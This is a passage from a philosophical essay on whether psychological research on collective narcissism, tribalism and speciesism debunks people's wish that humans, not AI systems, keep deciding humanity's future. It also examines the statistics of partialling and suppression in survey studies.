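These surveys include groups other than nations, which slightly strengthens the case for applying their findings to humanity, although a church or a circle of friends is not much like a species. The surveys are all correlational, and Eker and colleagues point out that causation could run the other way, with people who already think their group deserves more recognition starting to look to it for prestige. People may also not know their own motives, especially unflattering ones.

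Marchlewska and colleagues found a less direct sign that collective narcissism serves the person more than the group. They asked Poles whether they would leave the country for good if they could earn much more elsewhere in the European Union. Among people equally invested in being Polish, those higher in collective narcissism were more willing to leave. Secure identification was associated with wanting to stay. This would make sense if collective narcissists love their country partly for what it does for their self-image, because a large salary could do the same for them. But the question was hypothetical, and it was the researchers' only measure of loyalty.

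### When the need goes away

If frustrated needs produce an attachment, it should weaken when the needs are met. Suppose Ruth and Daniel work at the same hospital. Their manager posts the rota a day in advance and refuses most requests for leave, so neither can plan ahead. Both want humans to keep deciding humanity's future. Then a new manager lets the staff arrange their own shifts. A year later Daniel wants human authorship as much as ever, but Ruth has stopped caring about it.

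If nothing else relevant happened that year, Ruth's wish depended on her lack of control. A change to a hospital's rota did not lower the value of human authorship, so her wish did not depend closely on that value. This is good evidence for steps 1 and 2 in her case, but it would be better if the same thing happened to many people, since anyone can lose interest in a subject over a year.

It still leaves open which of her two attitudes was mistaken. The bad rota may have distorted her judgement, or a comfortable year may have made her complacent. People who have just recovered from a serious illness often value their health more than people who have been well for decades, and it isn't obvious that they value it too much. To debunk Ruth's earlier wish, we would have to explain why lacking control made her a worse judge. This is easy if she was mainly angry that humanity didn't get enough credit,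 since a rota has nothing to do with that, but much harder if she mainly wanted people to have a say, since she had learned from the rota what it is like not to have one.

Daniel's case shows that his wish doesn't depend on lacking control at work now, but he may have acquired it during an earlier period when he felt powerless. People who went hungry as children sometimes hoard food long after they can afford plenty, so an attitude can outlast the need that produced it. A different need, such as the need for self-esteem, might also be sustaining his wish. Even if no frustrated need ever contributed to it, he could still be wrong, since people can hold a mistaken view steadily whatever their circumstances.

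The closest test is the second experiment by Cichocka and colleagues, in which 154 Americans described something good that had happened to them. Collective narcissism averaged 2.14 among people who described something they had controlled, 2.51 among those who described something they had not, and 2.48 among those whose instructions did not mention control. So thinking about having control seems to have lowered collective narcissism, while thinking about lacking it made no difference. This gives some support to the expectation that Ruth's grievance will fade when her life improves.

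However, the result is fragile. The researchers had excluded 34 people who finished suspiciously fast, and the effect was not statistically significant when those people were included. The groups also did not differ in how much control they said they had in general, so the exercise may not have changed their sense of control, though the researchers suggest that people may avoid admitting to a lack of control straight after being reminded of it. Writing about a pleasant memory for a few minutes is also a much weaker change than a year of decent shifts, and the experiment measured feelings about America, not wishes about AI.

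### People with both attachments

The two attachments often occur together, so many people are less clear-cut cases than Ruth and Daniel. Eker and colleagues found that one motive, identifying with a group because membership fits the rest of one's values, was associated with both. Someone who says that being human is central to who she is could therefore have either attachment, or both.

This is awkward for selective debunking, which seems to sort attachments into those that can be debunked and those that can't. Suppose Naomi resents the lack of credit humans get but is also quietly glad to be human, and she is very sure that people should go on deciding humanity's future. Because she has both kinds of attachment, it is unclear whether the argument defeats her conviction.

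A selective debunker can reply that the debunking is only partial. People often discount opinions by degrees. If a restaurant critic is an old friend of the chef, readers may treat her five stars as four rather than ignore her review. Naomi should likewise be less sure than she feels, to a degree that depends on how much of her confidence comes from resentment.

But nobody knows how to work this out. The finding that self-esteem accounts for less than 4 per cent of the differences between people describes a population, and any one person could be far from the average. It does not mean that 4 per cent of Naomi's conviction comes from low self-esteem. Cichocka and colleagues warn that their results do not translate easily to individual cases.

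The effects of Naomi's motives may not simply add together either. If her secure attachment alone would have made her just as sure, her resentment adds nothing to her confidence, so she has nothing to discount. But her resentment may have affected her more than she realises, for example by making her read only the articles that agree with her. In that case, subtracting a little confidence isn't enough, and she needs to read the others.

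Naomi can at least watch whether the strength of her conviction depends on how her own life is going. If she feels most strongly about human authorship in weeks when her colleagues have ignored her, she has a reason to trust the feeling less in those weeks. This method is rough, but it doesn't require her to quantify anything.

So the reply works, but it makes the argument less decisive. Selective debunking can show most people that they are probably too confident in some of their reasons, but it usually can't show that they have no reason left.

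### Defensive people with good reasons

A defensive person may also have good arguments. Suppose Ruth argues, like Kulveit and colleagues, that once AI systems have made all the decisions for long enough, people may be unable to take back control. This argument is about institutions and power, and its strength doesn't depend on how impressive humanity's achievements are.

Selective debunkers can accept this, because step 3 concerns only the support that Ruth's attachment gives to her belief. If she also has an argument, the psychological explanation does not weaken it. It would be a mistake to reject the argument because of why she likes it, just as it would be a mistake to reject a proof because the mathematician wanted to annoy a rival.

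But someone can have a good reason for a belief without holding it for that reason. Suppose someone shows Ruth a reliable way for people to take decisions back from AI systems whenever they like. If she is relieved and becomes more relaxed about AI authorship, the argument was supporting her belief. If she immediately looks for another objection, her belief probably rested mostly on her attachment, even though a good reason for it was available.

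Some evidence also suggests that a defensive attachment affects how people judge information about their group. Marchlewska and colleagues asked Poles about recent films on difficult relations between Poles and Jews, including films that showed Poles mistreating Jews during and after the Second World War. People higher in collective narcissism were much more likely to call such films distorted or anti-Polish propaganda, with a correlation of .52. Secure identification was not linked to this reaction. The survey didn't establish whether any particular film was accurate, so people who called the films distorted weren't necessarily wrong. Still, collective narcissists' opinions of the films probably didn't depend only on the quality of the history.

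If people judge information about humanity in the same way, Ruth should be careful with arguments that flatter humans, including her own. She may have accepted them too easily, or dismissed replies that deserved an answer, so someone else should check them. Daniel has no grievance about credit, so he is better placed to judge whether people would lose the ability to take decisions back. If he finds that they would, he can use the argument, even if Ruth thought of it only because she was angry.

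## The views that both attachments are debunked, or neither

The case for debunking only Ruth's attachment depends on the claim that frustrated needs did not produce Daniel's. But something produced his attachment, and that cause may be no more connected to the value of human authorship than low self-esteem is. If so, the argument against Ruth also applies to Daniel. The opposite view is that a psychological explanation debunks neither attachment, because people can care about something as their own without believing anything that the explanation could discredit.

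Which view is more plausible depends on what exactly Ruth and Daniel believe. Someone who wants humans to keep deciding humanity's future might be thinking any of these things:

- "Humans are best." Humans decide more wisely than AI systems, or matter more than they do.
- "This is ours." People have been shaping humanity's course together for a long time, and they want to go on doing it.
- "Those affected should decide." People who have to live with a decision should have control over it.

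These are easy to confuse. Suppose a woman who has spent ten winters restoring a boat turns down a professional's offer to finish it. She might think she is the better carpenter. She might know she isn't, but want to finish the boat because it's hers. Or she might insist on deciding how to finish it because she will be the one aboard in bad weather.

### Calm attachments have causes too

"Secure" describes how a person holds an attachment, and people can hold mistaken views calmly. For example, a man who has believed in astrology for forty years may not mind when his friends laugh at it.

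Satisfied needs are also not obviously a better guide to value than frustrated ones. People who shop for food when hungry tend to buy too much, and people who shop right after a large lunch may buy too little. In both cases, their appetite doesn't depend on what the household will eat that week. The recall experiments count against Daniel in much the same way as they count against Ruth, because Americans' secure attachment to their country also depended partly on which memory they had just recalled.

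A selective debunker can reply that contented people can at least look at their group honestly. Some evidence supports this. Securely attached Poles were no more likely than others to dismiss films about Polish wrongdoing as propaganda. But suppose Daniel accepts every unflattering fact about humanity and remains just as attached to it. Then his attachment doesn't depend on humanity's merits, much as Kahane's doting mother would admire her son whatever he did. The steadiness that makes his attachment secure is therefore a reason to doubt that it is evidence of how good humans are.

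This is a serious problem for Daniel if his attachment is supposed to be evidence that humans are best, but much less of one if he only wants people to have a say. A debunker still has to identify the cause of his attachment and explain why that cause misleads people.

### Jaquet's argument about humans and animals

François Jaquet has developed an argument of this kind about the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, traces the belief largely to tribalism, an evolved tendency to favour members of one's own group over outsiders. His argument has four steps:

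1. People have an evolved tendency to favour their own group, and it leads them to form moral beliefs that would justify doing so.
2. This tendency largely shapes the belief that humans matter more than other animals.
3. The tendency is an unreliable source of moral beliefs.
4. So the belief is unjustified to the extent that it depends on the tendency.

The evidence for step 1 is strong. Billig and Tajfel split people into two groups at random, told them so, and asked each person to divide money among the others. Participants preferred to give their own group less money if the alternative was giving the other group more. Even in these arbitrary groups, they seem to have cared about keeping their own group ahead.

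Step 2 has weaker support. Jaquet points out that people almost everywhere draw a sharp line between humans and animals, and that they feel more for abused animals that are more closely related to humans. But people might feel more for a chimpanzee than for a lizard simply because a chimpanzee's face is easier to read. Jaquet also cites experiments by Viki and colleagues. In one, British participants matched names with words, and they paired French names with animal words such as "wild" more often than they did English names. This fits the idea that people treat animals as an outsider group, but it may reflect British attitudes to the French more than attitudes to animals. None of these studies tested whether reducing people's tribalism also weakens their belief about animals.

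Some philosophers doubt that most people favour humans as such, and suggest that people may favour only creatures with rich mental lives. Jaquet answers that nobody would farm severely disabled humans for meat, even those whose mental capacities are no greater than those of many animals. Jaquet (2025) defends the view that most people favour humans as such against three more recent challenges, which he thinks lead to implausible predictions about how people behave.

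Jaquet gives two reasons for step 3. The first is that evolution favours whatever spreads genes, and a belief can do that whether or not it is true, so tribalism could lead people to a true moral belief only by luck. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they think evolution tracks moral truth indirectly, for example by making people value survival, which they think is good. Jaquet's second reason, which doesn't depend on this dispute, is that tribalism has a bad record because it contributes to racism. He mentions a study in which applicants with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more invitations to interview than equally qualified applicants with black-sounding names.

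One objection is that if evolution also gave people their moral sense, the belief that speciesism is wrong would be just as suspect. Jaquet replies that moral thinking may be part of a general ability to reason, which evolved because it finds truths. He borrows Michael Huemer's comparison with eyesight, which helped our ancestors see things on Earth but also lets people see the stars. This reply is speculative, but Jaquet needs to show only that the evidence against tribalism is stronger than the evidence against moral thinking in general.

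Debunkers of human authorship also need something like this reply. If all moral beliefs were unjustified, the belief that people should decide their own future would be unjustified, but so would the belief that torture is wrong. This would give us no special reason to hand decisions to AI systems, and nobody could justifiably claim that we ought to.

### How much of Daniel's wish it reaches

Jaquet's argument doesn't depend on anyone feeling aggrieved. Billig and Tajfel's participants favoured groups they had belonged to for only a few minutes, though nobody had slighted those groups. So if tribalism produced Ruth's attachment, it could have produced Daniel's too, and his calmness wouldn't show otherwise.

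Psychologists have long disagreed about how closely loyalty and hostility are connected. According to Brewer's *Ingroup Love or Outgroup Hate*, the sociologist William Graham Sumner thought in 1906 that devotion to one's group and contempt for outsiders grow from the same situation, a view the psychologist Gordon Allport criticised. Daniel's goodwill towards humans and Ruth's resentment of machines probably have a common source if Sumner was right, but may not if Allport was. Even loyalty without hostility could come from tribalism, though, since people can favour their own group without disliking anybody.

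Jaquet's argument is limited by its target, the comparative belief that human interests count for more than the similar interests of animals. The belief that humans are best is also comparative, so his argument extends to it quite easily. If Ruth feels sure that humans matter more than any AI system ever could, and tribalism explains that feeling, then the feeling isn't evidence that they do.

Ruth might mean instead that humans make wiser decisions. Jaquet argues in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense* that a feature can justify only discrimination based on that same feature. On this principle, human wisdom would be a reason to let the wise decide, whether or not they were human. Ruth would then have to give up her position as soon as an AI system proved wiser, even if no one had debunked it.

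The other two thoughts don't imply that humans rank above anyone. A family that chooses its own wallpaper isn't claiming to have better taste than the neighbours. Daniel could accept that an AI system is wiser than he is, give its interests full weight if it has any, and still want people to decide how people live.

Tribalism might still have produced that wish. Daniel could check by imagining that humans could govern an intelligent species on a distant planet better than it governs itself. If he thinks that species should be left to run its own affairs, he is applying a general view about self-government, which tribalism alone would not lead him to. If he thinks humans should take over, he seems to want control for his own side. Most people have never thought about the question, so their answers might not be very stable, but tribalism and a general principle would at least lead to different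 answers.

Jaquet's *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* makes another debunking argument, which applies to less of Daniel's wish. It attributes speciesism to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Most people who eat meat also think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, and one way to ease the discomfort is to decide that animals don't matter much.

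Jaquet and Florian Cova tested this in three experiments. Meat-eaters first reported how often they ate meat. Some then read material that raised ethical reasons against eating it, such as the suffering of livestock, while others read material without ethical reasons, such as an article on the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. In all three, the first group agreed more strongly than the second with statements such as "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals", although someone persuaded by the ethical reasons would be expected to agree less.

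However, meat-eaters in the comparison groups agreed with speciesist statements too. Hill and Bertrand (2020), in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?*, therefore suggest that people are already speciesist and that dissonance only strengthens the belief. Jaquet answers that meat-eaters, including those in the comparison groups, feel some dissonance all the time. He notes that the 81 vegetarian participants mostly rejected the speciesist statements. But vegetarians may have given up meat because they already rejected speciesism. Jaquet also has other evidence against Hill and Bertrand's explanation. For example, people tend to think better of bulls when they consider bullfighting than when they consider veal. Still, the experiments show only that dissonance can increase the belief, so Hill and Bertrand could still be right.

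Even if Jaquet is right about meat, Daniel's wish to keep deciding humanity's future doesn't excuse anything he does to animals. Dissonance may become relevant if people come to suspect that AI systems can suffer but keep using them as before. They would then have a motive to believe that humans matter more than AI systems, but less of a motive to believe that people should govern themselves, because self-government doesn't require anyone to mistreat an AI system.

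### Caring about humanity as one's own

The philosopher Bernard Williams offered the best-known defence of caring about humans because they are human. In *The Human Prejudice* (2008), he agrees that humans have no special importance from the point of view of the universe. He thinks the idea of importance to the universe is an illusion, because the universe has no point of view. People who give humans special consideration need only mean that humans are "more important to us".

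If that's all Daniel means, a debunker has less to attack. Suppose a woman visits her mother in hospital every evening but never the patient in the next bed, and a psychologist explains to her that evolution made people love their parents. The woman hasn't claimed that her mother is a better person than the other patient, so she has no such claim to withdraw.

But she still believes that being someone's daughter is a good reason to visit, and a debunker can ask whether that belief is any more reliable. Samuel Scheffler's and Niko Kolodny's accounts of relationships help her here. On such accounts, part of valuing a friendship for its own sake is seeing it as a reason to do things for the friend. Someone who saw no more reason to help her friends than to help anybody else wouldn't value those friendships. Scheffler extends the idea to personal projects, which people also have reasons to continue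 because the projects are theirs.

This explains what valuing a relationship involves, but it doesn't prove that any particular relationship is worth valuing, so a debunker can still question whether it is. Jaquet thinks that the sense of special duties to family and friends comes from other evolved tendencies, such as a tendency to help relatives, and not from tribalism. But he adds that evolution produced those tendencies too, so beliefs about special duties may also be unjustified.

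This is the central disagreement between those who think a psychological explanation defeats both attachments and those who think it defeats neither. If evolved origins are enough to discredit Daniel's attachment to humanity, they seem to discredit the daughter's reason to visit her mother too. Most people will be far more confident that she has a reason than that any theory about evolution and moral truth is correct. A debunker can reply that evolution also explains this confidence, but he is then asking people to give up a great deal because of a disputed premise.

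Humanity is not much like a mother. Daniel will never meet most of the eight billion people he is attached to. A project may be a better comparison. People inherited languages, laws and unfinished arguments about how to live, changed them and passed them on. Someone might want people to continue this work in the way that the woman wants to finish her boat, and an offer from a more skilful worker wouldn't remove her reason to finish it. This seems to me the most reasonable way to understand the idea that humanity's course is ours. But people's reason to continue their project might not outweigh a very large benefit from letting AI systems take over, just as the woman's reason might not outweigh a serious risk of drowning her passengers.

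### Whether the same defence protects racism

The standard objection to Williams is that racists could use his defence, admitting that no race has cosmic importance but saying that theirs is more important to them. Some people have defended racial loyalty with the same comparison to family that helps Daniel. Kennedy (1997), in *My Race Problem and Ours*, discusses Alexander Crummell, a nineteenth-century black nationalist who held that a race is a family. Kennedy rejects this comparison and is sceptical of loyalties based on race, nation or religion. Someone who agrees with him has a good reason to be sceptical of loyalty to a species too.

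Williams has several answers, some better than others. One is that racists don't normally treat race alone as a reason. When challenged, they falsely claim that the people they exclude are less intelligent or less moral, which exposes their prejudice. By contrast, people rescue humans from a burning building just because they are human, and feel no need to give a further reason. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, reports a reply by the bioethicist Julian Savulescu: a racist could stop giving false reasons and treat race as a basic reason. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't do much to answer the objection. Williams himself concedes that the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice.

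Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on genes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half the population is made of silicon. People probably wouldn't be very bothered, so he concludes that species never mattered to them. Grau thinks they would still regard their silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being is not a biological one. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues cast some doubt on this, since participants were much less willing to say a woman was conscious after reading that she was a robot. But the participants had never lived next door to her, and people might treat a neighbour of thirty years quite differently.

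If Grau is right, defending human loyalty does not require substratism. It is also less clear whom the loyalty excludes. An AI system that had grown up among people and shared their lives might count as one of us, and then its decisions could be part of our common project.

Another of Williams's answers is that other animals cannot argue with us, so he thinks the only question about them is how humans should treat them. A white man who thought the only question about black people was how whites should treat them would already be prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves. This is a real difference between speciesism and racism, but it does little to defend favoring humans over AI systems, which can produce arguments, though it is disputed whether they have interests of their own to speak for. Williams thought that intelligent aliens would raise a new kind of question for the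 human prejudice if they arrived, and AI may raise it sooner.

The most promising answer is to limit what loyalty can justify. Members of a small nation may want their own parliament because the country is theirs. Most people find this acceptable, but would object if they wanted to run the parliament of the nation next door. Racial loyalty did its worst damage when people used it to control others or to exclude them from decisions that affected them. Williams notes that people tend to approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups and disapprove of it in dominant ones. He leaves open why. One plausible reason is that a subordinate group usually wants control of its own life, while a dominant group may already control other people's lives.

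This answer works, but it relies on more than loyalty, because it lets people be loyal to a group only as long as they don't take decisions away from others who are affected. So the idea that humanity's course is ours depends partly on the idea that those affected should decide.

### Deciding as the people affected

Williams ends with a story that is close to AI authorship of humanity's course. Benevolent and reasonable aliens arrive who have been much more successful than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence makes societies unstable, so they plan to painlessly remove people's prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans want to cooperate and others want to resist. Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, which he regards as a perfectly good ethical idea that people already use.

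Grau quotes Peter Singer, who made the case against speciesism famous, as replying that people should ignore the tribal instinct to support their own species and join the side that does what is right. Savulescu allows people to resist aliens who want to kill them, on grounds of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether resistance could be morally justified.

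But resisters also have a moral reason that neither Singer nor Williams makes much of here, which is that someone else is deciding what they should be like. Suppose the newcomers are humans from an old colony on another planet who govern far better than we do and plan to make the same changes to our minds and customs without asking. Most people would object on this ground about as strongly, though loyalty to their species would give them no reason to take sides. So Williams's story does not show that the resisters need species loyalty.

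Now suppose the aliens ask first, and after years of discussion everyone freely agrees to the changes. Anyone who still objected on humanity's behalf would be relying on something like loyalty. Someone who cared only that those affected should decide would have little to object to, as long as people could change their minds later.

The claim that those affected should decide therefore doesn't require attachment to a group. If engineers want to flood a valley for a reservoir, a person who has never met the villagers may still think they should have a say, even if her own group would get the water and tribalism would push her the other way. The belief could still be false or have another suspect cause, such as an evolved dislike of being dominated. But people can give reasons for it. The villagers know things about their lives that the engineers don't, they can object when a plan goes wrong,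 and they are the ones who lose their homes. Explaining why someone likes these reasons doesn't refute them.

The strongest objection concerns competence rather than psychology. Parents make decisions for small children, even though those decisions affect the children. If AI systems became as much wiser than adults as adults are than toddlers, perhaps they should decide for adults. Daniel can reply that parents are supposed to prepare their children to take over. Williams observes that oppressed groups come of age when they speak for themselves, but animals never will, so humans will always act as their trustees. If AI governed permanently, people would be in the animals' position. That would be a large loss for creatures who can understand and discuss the decisions made for them, though someone who cares only about how well people's lives go may find it acceptable.

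The principle also supports less than some people want it to. It lets humans delegate some of the work of deciding. A patient can let a surgeon choose the instruments and still decide whether to have the operation, and people could let an AI system draft a tax code while keeping the power to reject it. The principle also doesn't give humans the only say. Humanity's course affects animals and future people, and it affects AI systems too if they have interests, so a consistent believer in the principle might have to give some AI systems a say.

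The worry about losing control over one's life has very little to do with AI authorship, because nobody loses that control when a machine writes a novel she can ignore. Someone who objects to a single AI-made novel must have a different reason. If her reason is that humans are best, Jaquet's argument seriously threatens it. If she sees literature as a conversation people have had with each other for thousands of years and wants it to continue, she is in a better position, because she can object without claiming that the machine writes badly.

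## Whether the two attachments can be measured separately

Selective debunking requires that psychologists can tell Ruth's attachment from Daniel's. They mostly do this by partialling, which means statistically removing what two overlapping questionnaires share. Most of the evidence about frustrated needs also depends on this method. If partialling is misleading, a selective debunker could still be right, but she would have little evidence.

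### A worked example

Golec de Zavala (2019), in *Collective Narcissism and In-Group Satisfaction Are Associated With Different Emotional Profiles*, surveyed 570 Polish adults. They rated five statements expressing collective narcissism about Poland and four expressing satisfaction with being Polish, then reported how much they experienced emotions such as sadness, fear, guilt and hostility. The correlations were:

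- Collective narcissism and in-group satisfaction: .69
- Collective narcissism and negative emotion: .13
- In-group satisfaction and negative emotion: −.10

These three numbers are enough to calculate a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two things when a third is held constant. If N is collective narcissism, S is satisfaction and E is negative emotion, the formula is:

$$r_{NE\cdot S}=\frac{r_{NE}-r_{NS}\,r_{SE}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{NS}^2)(1-r_{SE}^2)}}$$

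The top line is .13 − (.69 × −.10), which is .199. The bottom line is .720, so the partial correlation is .28. Swapping N and S gives −.26 for satisfaction. (The published figure is −.27, presumably because it comes from unrounded correlations.)

When each attachment is controlled for the other, their weak correlations with negative emotion become moderate ones with opposite signs. Poles higher in collective narcissism reported more negative emotion than others who were equally satisfied with being Polish, and those who were more satisfied reported less than others who were equally narcissistic about Poland.

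Partialling leaves a residual, which is the difference between a person's score and the score expected from the other questionnaire. Two people with the same residual can have very different scores, just as a six-year-old and a fifteen-year-old can both be five centimetres taller than average for their age.

Suppose a Polish woman in this survey scored 6.5 out of 7 for satisfaction. People with that score averaged about 5.4 for collective narcissism, so if she scored 6, her residual is 0.6. A man who scored 3 for satisfaction would be expected to score about 3 for collective narcissism, so if he scored 3.6, his residual is also 0.6. After partialling, they count as equally narcissistic about Poland, even though she is very proud of the country and resents its treatment, while he doesn't much like being Polish and mildly disagrees that Poland deserves more recognition.

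Suppression occurs when controlling for one variable strengthens or reverses another variable's relationship with an outcome. Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006), in *The Perils of Partialling*, describe a classic case from 1941. A test of mechanical ability predicted who would fly well, but scores also partly reflected how well candidates could read the instructions. Controlling for verbal ability made the test a better predictor. Golec de Zavala thinks in-group satisfaction has a similar effect, because most people who are narcissistic about their group are also glad to belong to it, and this gladness hides how bad they otherwise feel.

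Collective narcissism had a correlation of .25 with positive emotions, such as joy and calm, before partialling and −.01 after it, so it matters which score is meant. Poles who were more narcissistic about Poland reported more positive emotion than other Poles, as well as slightly more negative emotion. The idea that collective narcissists are miserable therefore fits the residual score better than it fits the people who score high on the original measure.

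### The same pattern with hostility

The best-known evidence for opposite signs is about hostility to outsiders. *The paradox of in-group love* (Golec de Zavala, Cichocka and Bilewicz, 2013) reports five surveys. Three asked Polish or British students how warmly they felt towards other peoples, such as Germans and Jews, and one asked a representative sample of Poles whether they would accept members of seven minorities as co-workers, neighbours or in-laws. The fifth, the only one not about a nation, asked students at a London university about students from rival universities.

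Dyduch-Hazar, Mrozinski and Golec de Zavala (2019), in *Collective Narcissism and In-Group Satisfaction Predict Opposite Attitudes Toward Refugees*, asked Poles in two surveys whether Syrian refugees were dangerous and hostile to Poland. Dyduch-Hazar and Mrozinski (2021), in *Opposite associations of collective narcissism and in-group satisfaction with intergroup aggression*, asked whether revenge is pleasant, using statements such as "Revenge gives me pleasure".

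In the table, "positive attachment" means whichever measure of satisfaction, identification or patriotism the survey used. Except in the first row, the partialled figures come from applying the formula above to the published correlations.

| Survey and outcome | Overlap | Collective narcissism, raw | Collective narcissism, partialled | Positive attachment, raw | Positive attachment, partialled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
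| 570 Poles: negative emotion | .69 | .13 | .28 | −.10 | −.27 |
| 85 Polish students: coldness to four peoples | .50 | .26 | .34 | −.07 | −.24 |
| 81 British students: coldness to two peoples | .40 | .23 | .30 | −.11 | −.23 |
| 974 Poles: rejection of minorities | .33 | .27 | .30 | −.04 | −.14 |
| 267 Polish students: coldness to three peoples | .52 | .21 | .27 | −.04 | −.18 |
| 241 London students: coldness to rival universities | .36 | .14 | .19 | −.11 | −.17 |
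| 1,066 Poles: seeing refugees as hostile | .69 | .49 | .44 | .27 | −.11 |
| 419 Poles: seeing refugees as hostile | .65 | .39 | .43 | .10 | −.22 |
| 401 Poles: finding revenge pleasant | .64 | .04 | .23 | −.21 | −.31 |
| 274 Polish students: finding revenge pleasant | .54 | .11 | .19 | −.09 | −.18 |

The later papers report standardised regression coefficients, which use a different scale. The coefficients for collective narcissism are .72 and .67 in the first and second refugee surveys, and .29 and .23 in the first and second revenge surveys. For satisfaction, they are −.24 and −.37 in the refugee surveys, and −.40 and −.20 in the revenge surveys.

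The link between collective narcissism and hostility doesn't depend much on partialling. In all seven surveys about outsiders, people who scored higher on collective narcissism were more hostile or suspicious even before the researchers controlled for anything. In the revenge surveys, however, the raw correlations were close to zero.

The findings on secure attachment depend much more on controlling for collective narcissism. In the 2013 surveys, people who were more positive about their group were hardly any warmer to outsiders. In the first refugee survey, Poles who were gladder to be Polish were more likely to think that refugees were hostile. They were less likely to think so only when compared with equally narcissistic Poles. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a politician who wanted to know whether proud Poles are suspicious of refugees would want the first one.

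### What is left after partialling

According to Lynam and colleagues, the main danger of partialling is that researchers no longer know what they are measuring. Among 696 prison inmates, they found that residual scores for aggression and psychopathy bore little resemblance to the raw scores. They consider suppression the hardest case to interpret because the relationship it reveals was absent or weaker in the original scores, so researchers can't attribute it to whatever the original questionnaire measured.

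Their formulas imply that when two questionnaires correlate at .69, partialling removes 48 per cent of the variance in each. The residual still correlates with the original score at .72, so partialling changes the score a lot but leaves much of it intact.

A high residual is harder to interpret. Dyduch-Hazar and Mrozinski describe residual collective narcissism as entitlement on behalf of a group without the sense of belonging to a valuable one. This doesn't sound like Ruth, who is angry on humanity's behalf because she thinks so highly of it. The residual could describe somebody who finds humanity rather disappointing but still takes offense when an AI company insults it. Such people may exist, but the theory of collective narcissism was not mainly about them.

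The secure residual seems to describe Daniel, who is glad to be human and has no grievance, but people like him may be uncommon. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .69 means that about 13 per cent of people are above average in satisfaction and below average in collective narcissism. Fewer than one person in a thousand would be at least a standard deviation above average in the first and at least a standard deviation below average in the second, so a survey of 570 people probably wouldn't include anyone like that. With the correlation of .33 in the representative Polish survey, the 13 per cent would rise to about 20 per cent.

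Partialling also makes the two attachments look more opposed than they are. The two raw scores in the worked example correlate at .69, so the two residuals must correlate at −.69. In that survey, a single number gives the same result. Subtracting each person's standardised satisfaction score from her standardised collective narcissism score gives a difference that correlates with negative emotion at .29, as strongly as any weighted combination of the two questionnaires. So the finding may simply be that people feel worse the more their grievance about the group exceeds their gladness at belonging to it, which isn't evidence of two attachments with separate causes.

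### Errors and other questionnaires

No questionnaire measures an attitude perfectly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) argue that even small measurement errors can undermine a claim to have controlled for a variable. If a satisfaction questionnaire misses some of people's satisfaction, partialling out its scores won't remove the part it missed.

Random error probably didn't create these opposite signs, though. It makes partialling incomplete, which leaves the results closer to the raw correlations and so tends to hide opposite signs. In the first refugee survey, for example, Dyduch-Hazar and colleagues used a model that removes random error and got a coefficient of −.24 for satisfaction, while the ordinary scores would have given about −.13. The questionnaires in the worked example were also quite reliable. The consistency index was .90 for collective narcissism and, by Lynam's formula, would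 still be about .81 for the residual.

Errors that both questionnaires share are more worrying. Suppose some people agree with almost any questionnaire item. They will score high on both collective narcissism and satisfaction, even if the two attitudes are unrelated. The satisfaction score then helps identify people whose narcissism scores this habit inflates, just as the verbal test helped identify candidates who did well on the mechanical test by reading well. If only collective narcissism makes people hostile, satisfaction will appear to go with less hostility after partialling, even though it has no effect on how people treat outsiders.

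If collective narcissism goes with hostility, then any measure that overlaps with collective narcissism but has no raw correlation with hostility will correlate negatively with hostility once collective narcissism is controlled for. In the representative Polish survey, positive attachment had a raw correlation with hostility of −.04 and a partial correlation of −.14. If the raw correlation had been zero, the partial correlation would still have been about −.10. So most of the apparent tolerance of securely attached Poles follows from the overlap between the two questionnaires, and how to interpret that tolerance depends on why they overlap.

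The results also depend on which questionnaire measures secure identification. The 2013 surveys used five different measures. One asked British students whether being British was an important part of their identity, but people can consider their nationality important without being glad about it.

Another study measured constructive patriotism, an attachment that welcomes criticism of one's country, partly by whether participants agreed that people who love Poland should notice its problems and work to correct them. Golec de Zavala and colleagues think this comes closest to non-narcissistic attachment. If so, the measure should have distinguished people like Daniel without statistical controls. But its raw correlation with hostility was only −.04, and its correlation with collective narcissism was .52. When the researchers controlled for blind patriotism, an uncritical loyalty to one's country,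 instead of collective narcissism, the link between constructive patriotism and hostility was no longer statistically significant.

Golec de Zavala (2024) accepts in *Authoritarians and "revolutionaries in reverse"* that results can conflict depending on how much a measure of attachment captures collective narcissism as well as satisfaction. Researchers could avoid some of these conflicts by asking about security directly, for example whether people would be just as glad to belong to the group if nobody else admired it. Lynam and colleagues similarly recommend narrow, reliable and clearly distinct measures because they leave less overlap to remove.

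### How well the pattern holds up

Defenders of partialling can point out that chance is a poor explanation for the results, because the pattern of signs was the same in all ten surveys in the table. The surveys used different questionnaires and different outsiders, and one studied a group that wasn't a nation, though eight of the ten samples were Polish. Replication doesn't help much with the objection about shared errors, because the same flaw could recur in every survey.

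A better reply is that the researchers expected the pattern. When the overlap between individual narcissism and self-esteem is removed, narcissism predicts antisocial behaviour more strongly and self-esteem is associated with less of it. In 2013, Golec de Zavala and colleagues predicted the same pattern for groups. Lynam and colleagues accept that suppression can be informative when a theory explains it. A theory that predicted the suppression deserves more credit than one invented afterwards.

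Researchers don't always have such a theory. In the first refugee survey, collective narcissism had a raw correlation of .23 with hostility to refugees, but its coefficient was −.16 when the analysis controlled for satisfaction and the belief that refugees were hostile. Dyduch-Hazar and colleagues call this difficult to interpret, and nobody concludes from it that pure collective narcissism makes people like refugees. They had predicted the reversal for satisfaction, so they had more reason to take that reversal seriously. But partialling can evidently also produce reversals that mean little, and a reader can't identify them from the coefficients alone.

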